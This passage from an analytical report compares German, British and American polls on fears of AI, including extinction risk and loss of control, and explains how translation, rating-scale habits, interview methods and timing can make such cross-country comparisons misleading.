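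The low scores are also compatible with Bitkom's survey of November 2026, in which 49 percent of Germans feared extinction by AI, because people can fear a disaster that they think unlikely. Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys, since Bitkom published its survey more than a year after YouGov's poll and two months after the insiders' warnings of September 2026. Comparing Bitkom's 49 percent with the American 16 percent therefore doesn't show that Germans are three times as afraid.

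The American and German surveys show opposite age patterns. Among Americans, 21 percent of those under 30 named AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11 percent of those aged 65 and over. In Bitkom's survey, fear rose with age. Young Americans may be gloomier about AI than young Germans. The surveys' different questions could also explain the reversal, since older people may fear AI and still rank nuclear war or a pandemic above it.

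In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in Germany, Britain, the United States, France and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the survey as one of several polls in which about 60 percent of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. They combine the countries, so Germans could be well above or below that figure. Respondents also ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. If Germans resemble the other respondents, most of them worry about losing control of AI but rank other problems higher.

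### What can mislead in these comparisons

Translation can change the meaning of a poll question even when pollsters intend the two versions to be identical. The German word *Gefahr* covers both "danger" and "threat". A Briton who hears that AI is a threat may imagine something already heading towards them, while a German who hears *Gefahr* may think of a remote possibility and agree more readily. Fewer Germans would probably agree if the question used *Bedrohung*, which is closer to "threat".

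Ipsos asked Germans whether AI products *begeistern* them, which means to fill them with enthusiasm. The English word "excited" is easier to agree with because it also describes tense anticipation, so the survey may understate German excitement relative to British excitement. *Nervös* is much closer to "nervous", so translation probably doesn't explain the 21-point gap in nervousness.

YouGov asked whether AI had so far had a positive or negative effect on various areas of life. In Germany, positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 43 points for transport and 39 points for fighting crime. No other country exceeded 26 points for transport or 14 for crime. These differences are large enough that the question's wording is worth checking. Germans may see real benefits in these areas, or they may have understood the question as being about what AI could do.

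Comparisons are also difficult because people in different countries can use rating scales differently. In YouGov's surveys, 83 percent of Germans said they understood a great deal or a fair amount about what AI is, compared with 65 percent of Britons and 62 percent of Americans. The gap between Germans and Americans was much smaller when Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, with 51 percent of Germans and 47 percent of Americans saying "a lot". Germans may know more about AI, or they may rate their own knowledge more generously. Researchers can test for differences in scale use by asking everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary person's knowledge. If Germans also give that person higher marks, part of the gap comes from how they use the scale.

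The interview method matters most for Pew's American figures. Germans and Britons spoke to an interviewer, which can make answers milder, while many Americans answered online. YouGov surveyed all three publics online and also found Germans the least negative, so the method can't explain the whole difference. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI* (2026), a survey for Google in 21 countries, sampled Americans differently from Germans and Britons. The Americans came from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, while Ipsos found Germans and Britons through ordinary online panels and by inviting people as they browsed the internet.

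Pew, YouGov, Ipsos and bidt finished all these interviews before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Social Europe reported Mandate's results that month but gave no interview dates. Comparisons between polls taken before and after the resignation can look convincing by accident. For example, 64 percent appears in both the Future of Life Institute's American poll on superintelligence, released in October 2025, and YouGov's German poll on a conditional pause in September 2026. The match doesn't show whether the two countries agree, because the questions differed and the German interviews began days after Coxon's warning.

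YouGov could run a better test cheaply. Its American tables list the extinction question as a tracking question, which means YouGov asks it repeatedly. If YouGov repeated it in all nine countries and published each country's figure, the results would show whether the warnings of 2026 changed German opinion more or less than British and American opinion.
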